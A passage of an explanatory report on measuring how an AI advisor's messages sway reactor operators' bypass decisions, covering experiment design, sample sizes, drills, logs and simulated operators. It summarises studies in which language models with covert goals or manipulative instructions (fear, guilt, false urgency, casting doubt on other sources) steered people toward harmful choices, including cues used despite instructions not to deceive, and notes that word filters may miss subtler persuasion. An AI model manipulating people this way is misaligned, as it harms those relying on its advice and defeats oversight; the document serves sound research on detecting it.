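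The measure becomes unreliable when the operator's first estimate is already close to the advice. An operator who starts at 108 minutes, is advised 110 and ends at 104 scores (104 − 108) / (110 − 108) = −2, so researchers should decide how to treat such cases before they collect any data. An average can also hide differences between operators. A mean of 0.5 could come from a crew who all moved halfway to the advice, or from one in which half ignored the advice and half copied it, including its errors.

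For probabilities, the weight depends on the scale. If an operator gives a sensor fault a 50% chance, reads "97%" and moves to 90%, the weight is 40/47, or 0.85. In log odds, the natural scale for evidence, it is only 0.63. Neither number shows whether the operator's decision changed. If a bypass requires a 99.6% probability of a fault, the decision is "no bypass" at both 50% and 90%.

When operators choose between options, researchers can measure the rate of switching, which is the share of people initially disagreeing with the advice who agree with it afterwards. Suppose the advisor recommends a sensor test to 100 operators. Sixty already want a test and 40 want a bypass, but ten of the 40 change their minds. Seventy operators now agree with the advisor, but the rate of switching is 10/40, or 25%. Some of those ten might have switched anyway after another look at the trends, so the plant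 also needs a comparison group that gets no advice.

Appropriate reliance, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, requires two counts. Suppose 100 operators each do one drill with right advice and one with wrong advice, and a plant compares two ways of writing the message:

| Message | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
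| Recommendation with reasons | 80 | 40 | 60% |
| Evidence table | 70 | 10 | 40% |

The second message leads to better decisions in 160 of 200 drills, compared with 140 for the first, but a manager who looked only at acceptance would choose the first. These totals understate the second message's advantage if a wrong bypass costs 250 times as much as a needless stop.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, counted good and bad switches separately. Their 233 participants discussed imaginary financial or emotional problems with an AI. Each problem had one best option and three harmful ones. After talking about money with a neutral AI, people switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases and to a harmful one in 28.3%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for harmful switches.) Subtracting the harmful switches from the good ones would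 make the AI appear to have almost no effect, even though people changed their choice in 60% of cases. When the AI had a hidden aim, people switched to the best option in 5.3% of cases and to a harmful one in 61.4%.

People's opinions of the advisor can't replace these counts. In the financial problems, 86.8% of people who had talked to the AI with the hidden aim called it helpful, not far below the 97.5% for the neutral one. Costello and colleagues found that people even rated an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative than one that argued against it.

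### Separating information from presentation

An operator's change of decision doesn't show what caused it. Learning that the second thermometer sits beside the cooling coil is a good reason to reconsider, but a remark about the lost batch is a much poorer one. An experiment with three groups can help separate these influences. All three see the same trends, instrument diagram and maintenance log. The first gets nothing more, the second also gets a neutral summary in the plant's agreed format, and the third gets the advisor's own message instead of the summary.

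The second group's result minus the first's estimates the effect of information. The third's minus the second's estimates the effect of presentation. Suppose the plant runs two kinds of drill. In one, a technician has confirmed the sensor fault and another protection is in place, so a bypass is justified. In the other, nobody has tested the sensor. With invented results:

| What operators see | Request a bypass when it is justified | Request a bypass when it is not |
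|---|---|---|
| Data only | 30% | 12% |
| Data and neutral summary | 45% | 10% |
| Data and the advisor's own message | 50% | 15% |

The summary raised justified requests by 15 points and lowered unjustified ones by two, as good information should. The advisor's message then raised both by five points. An equal increase in both suggests that the message's wording favours bypasses whatever the state of the plant.

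The data already contain every fact, so "information" here means helping operators notice and understand the facts. If the advisor's message omits the thermometer's position, the third group's result will also reflect that omission. Isolating the effect of wording requires both texts to contain the same facts.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The only version of the AI that did credibly worse than the standard one was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. A version that gave only facts did about as well as the standard one. So did a version that kept its replies short, although it used about half as many words (588 per conversation instead of 1,226) and made a third fewer claims. These results fit the idea that the AI persuades mostly through the information it gives, and they suggest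 that a word limit alone may not weaken an advisor much. Hackenburg and colleagues did remove the AI's lead over debaters with a limit, but theirs cut its claims by about two thirds and also slowed its replies.

The information that moves operators may be false, so its effect isn't always good. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a study in which researchers checked nearly half a million claims by chatbots. Arguments packed with facts persuaded people most but tended to be less accurate. Someone should therefore check the neutral summary against the plant's records before the experiment, and check the advisor's messages afterwards.

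The middle group may not be neutral either. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, a model that was not told to persuade still shifted people's opinions compared with a control group. A fixed summary that engineers have agreed on is safer than asking a language model to be neutral, though it will also have some slant.

If operators in the third group can question the advisor, that group's result also includes the effect of conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations changed attitudes 41% to 52% more than single messages did. A plant whose advisor answers questions would need a fourth group that reads the advisor's message but can't reply.

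### How many operators a test needs

The usual formula for the number of people per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares requesting a bypass in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 10% to 15%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680,

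or about 700 with a few spare for people who drop out. Three groups would need 2,100. Smaller effects take far more:

| Rise in bypass requests | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 12.5% | 2,500 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 |

No plant has 2,100 reactor operators, but a plant can put the same operators through many simulated trips. If 34 operators each faced 20 trips in each of the three formats, the plant would have 680 decisions per format. Comparing each operator's own decisions across formats would cancel out stable differences between cautious and bold people.

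Keeping each operator in a single format would be much less efficient. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so 20 decisions by one person carry less information than one decision from each of 20 people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which means about 99 operators in each group, or nearly 300 in all.

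The figure of 34 assumes that wording affects all operators about equally. If wording sways only a few people, the plant needs to test more operators, and extra trips per operator won't help. The figure also covers only one kind of drill, so measuring justified and unjustified bypasses separately doubles the work. At ten minutes per trip, 60 trips already take ten hours of simulator time per operator.

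Repetition also changes how people behave. A real operator might see a few trips a year, but by the twentieth simulated one, everybody knows the study is about bypasses. An operator who has read about the thermometer's position in a neutral summary may look for it in the next trip, which makes the formats seem more alike than they are. Engineers can reduce these problems by mixing in other faults and varying the order. They should also withhold the correct diagnoses until the end, since experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that feedback changes how much people rely on an advisor.

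An experiment can also use fewer people if operators state a probability instead of making a decision. If the advisor's wording moved that probability by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people), about 120 operators per group would be enough to detect the change. But a change in a stated probability may never lead to a bypass request.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

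The largest study designed to measure manipulation in this way is by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in total, and each covered one subject in one country. Participants gave an opinion, talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards, and gave their opinion again. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking a bonus payment.

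The model always had a covert goal, and in one version it was also instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and remarks that make people doubt their own perception. In the public policy conversations, these cues appeared in 30.3% of that version's replies. They still appeared in 8.8% of replies when the model had only the goal and was instructed not to deceive anyone.

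The table gives the share of people who switched to the side the model or the cards favoured, among those who started on the other side. The percentages follow from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Information cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

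In public policy, telling the AI to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, but switching did not differ significantly from when the AI had only a covert goal. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found that giving one of their AIs a list of psychological tactics made it no better at steering people to harmful options.

In health, however, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards, perhaps because its safety training made it repetitive, or because the cards looked like reviews by real users and were unusually persuasive.

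Because the cards were slanted too, the effect could well be larger when compared with no advice. The model could also supply more facts than the six cards contained, so the study can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of its presentation.

People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had cast doubt on other sources of information or spoken ill of some group. These are only correlations, since the model may have turned to fear when a conversation was already going badly. But they suggest that screening an advisor's messages for alarming words could miss some of the more persuasive ones. "The maintenance log is often wrong" might move an operator further than "No responsible operator would wait", and a filter would be less likely to catch it.

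The cue counts are uncertain because the researchers used a language model as the judge, and it was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of difficult ones. The figures of 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore best read as a comparison between two sets of instructions.

Changes in opinion were also larger than changes in action. In finance, 62% of people switched to the fund the model promoted, compared with 35% for the cards, but the share who staked their bonus on their chosen strategy rose only from 52% to 60%. These outcomes aren't directly comparable, because people could stake the bonus on a strategy the model had opposed. Even so, a plant should measure bypass requests as well as beliefs.

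Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the results for one subject did not predict those for the others well. Plant managers should therefore not assume that any of these percentages would hold for their operators.

### How developers use such tests

Google uses these experiments when it decides whether to release a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

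Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the rule. Gemini 3 Pro changed minds more effectively than the material without AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and it stayed below the "alert threshold". Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the exploratory critical level for manipulation. The model also stayed below the critical levels for the other risks, so the company judged it acceptable to release.

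An alert threshold is meant to warn staff before a model reaches the critical level. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff then assess how close the model is and plan a response, usually extra safety training or monitoring. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may adjust the threshold instead. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

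Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also tests models for persuasion and manipulation. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks it classifies as intolerable.

These thresholds concern large-scale harm, mostly from deliberate misuse. A model could stay well below them and still double the number of unjustified bypass requests at one plant. A comparison with earlier models is even less useful to a plant that had no advisor before, because those models might also have been persuasive enough to cause this problem.

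### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a persuasive AI. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion when people use a chatbot as they like. Kalla randomly divided the 3,160 participants into three groups. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

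Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a conversation about politics.

Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. But operators are expected to consult the advisor, and when a reactor trips, the subject appears on their screens without the software having to raise it. An operator at 3:10 a.m. is therefore more like a participant in the open conversation, at least in terms of attention.

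The advisor's aim may still be hidden, as in Kalla's first group. The amount of exposure seems to explain that group's small result better than the hidden aim does, since few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. Hiding the aim probably wasn't the cause, because Akbulut and colleagues also gave their model a covert goal, and it moved people a long way once they had to talk to it. The experiments by Sabour and colleagues support the same conclusion. Kalla's groups differed in both exposure and openness, so the field experiment alone can't separate their effects.

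There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. People may have held their political views for years, whereas the operator formed an opinion about the sensor a few minutes ago, which should make the operator easier to persuade. But the operator can look at the temperature trend, which is a better check than most voters have on an economic policy. The open conversation also came at the end of the experiment, so its effect may have had less time to fade.

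Telling operators about the advisor's aim could reduce its influence, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in which disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, a similar warning made no detectable difference. The first experiment presented the chatbot as part of a political campaign, which people may have expected to be biased, while the second dealt with evidence about conspiracy theories. In any case, a plant that has told its advisor to minimise downtime should say so on the screen.

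Even an effect of one percentage point could matter at a reactor. Suppose a hidden slant in the advisor's wording raised bypass requests by one point on real alarms, and supervisors approved all of them. In 1,000 trips, 700 of them real, the plant would have seven more wrong bypasses, which would cost $350 million at an average loss of $50 million each. A simulator study with 34 operators would probably miss this effect, so "no significant difference" would not show that the wording was harmless.

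### Planted wrong advice in drills

An advisor's real mistakes are too rare to show whether a plant's operators follow wrong advice. If the plant has seven real alarms a year and the advisor wrongly recommends overriding 5% of them, operators would see such a recommendation about once every three years. In a drill, the instructor can include one whenever it is useful.

Drills give direct evidence, because the instructor knows the right answer and can watch what the operator checks. But a reliable estimate takes many drills. If 30 operators each get one planted piece of wrong advice and none follow it, the true rate of following could still be as high as 10%, since at that rate the chance of nobody following it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

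The main weakness of drills is that people expect tricks in them. An operator looking for the planted error will check more carefully than one on an ordinary night shift, so drills probably underestimate how often people follow wrong advice. To counter this, the instructor can make the errors rarer and include them in exercises about something else. Drills also contain only mistakes that somebody thought of.

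Secrecy would make the test more realistic, but the people being tested may object to it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which researchers from the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. A plant should tell operators that some exercises will include wrong advice, without saying which ones. It should never test them with wrong advice while the reactor is running, because somebody might act on it before the instructor could step in.

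### Periods without the advisor

Engineers could also switch the advisor off for randomly chosen weeks and compare the bypass requests. This would measure the advisor's total influence under real conditions, including any effect on the operator's attention. The weeks have to be chosen at random, because if a manager switched the advisor on only for difficult periods, it would appear to cause the difficulties.

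Trips are too rare for this to work at one plant. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 1,360 trips in total, or 136 years at ten trips a year. Fifty similar plants could pool their results and finish in under three years, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

The periods without the advisor may not show what operators would have done if they had never had one. People who have read its diagnoses for a year may reason as it does even when it is off, and others may have lost practice. Switching it off could also be dangerous if the crew depends on it for warnings. Delaying the advice until the operator has recorded a first judgment avoids the worst of these problems and gives the plant an initial and a final answer for every trip. The delay shouldn't apply to an instruction to keep the feed off.

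### Logs of override requests

A log is easy to keep and covers real decisions. For each trip, it could record the operator's first judgment, the advisor's exact message, the request, the supervisor's decision and the result of the sensor test. Engineers could then calculate how often operators switched diagnoses and how often they switched to a wrong one.

A log is easy to misread if it doesn't record what operators judged before they saw the advice. Suppose the advisor recommended a bypass on 12 of 40 trips, and operators requested one on ten of those 12 (83%) and on two of the other 28 (7%). The gap between these rates may overstate the advisor's influence, because the advisor recommends bypasses when the evidence for a sensor fault is strong, and the operators can see the same evidence. They might have requested most of the ten without the advice.

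Logs also don't record a bypass that the operator considered and decided against, or an informal conversation with the supervisor. Operators who know that managers count their requests may write reasons that look good in the log, or stop making justified requests.

A sudden change after a software update is still worth investigating. With ten trips a year, the plant would be slow to notice such a change from bypass requests alone, so it should also track how often operators accept the advisor's everyday suggestions about pumps and valves. These are far more common, though operators may consider them less carefully than advice about a safety lock.

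### Simulated operators

Because operators are scarce, researchers sometimes replace them with software. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates psychologists who review an AI's assessments of depression and trauma. Each simulated psychologist accepts the assessment, raises or lowers it, or defers the decision, and the system logs every action. In 480,000 simulations based on 276 clinical interviews, adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%.

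That number is weak evidence about real psychologists, because Cenacchi and colleagues chose the probabilities that drive the simulated ones. For instance, the starting weight for accepting an assessment is 0.7 when the estimated risk is high and 0.2 when it is low. Another rule turns a rejection into an acceptance if the rejection's probability falls below a set level, so some of the effect of adding friction is probably built in. Running more simulations would make the result more precise, but it would still depend on these assumptions.

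A language model playing an operator would be more flexible, but it could still behave differently from a person. Akbulut and colleagues used language models to simulate members of the public with different levels of knowledge and resistance. A model instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated people, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real ones. When it had only a covert goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think this is because simulated people converse differently.

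Simulated operators are more useful for testing the advisor than for predicting what the crew will do. Engineers could have them raise thousands of objections to a sensor diagnosis, pick out the advisor's replies that add pressure or drop a fact, and show those to real operators in the simulator. Before the first real shift depends on the log, engineers could also use simulated operators to check that it records every first judgment and every request.
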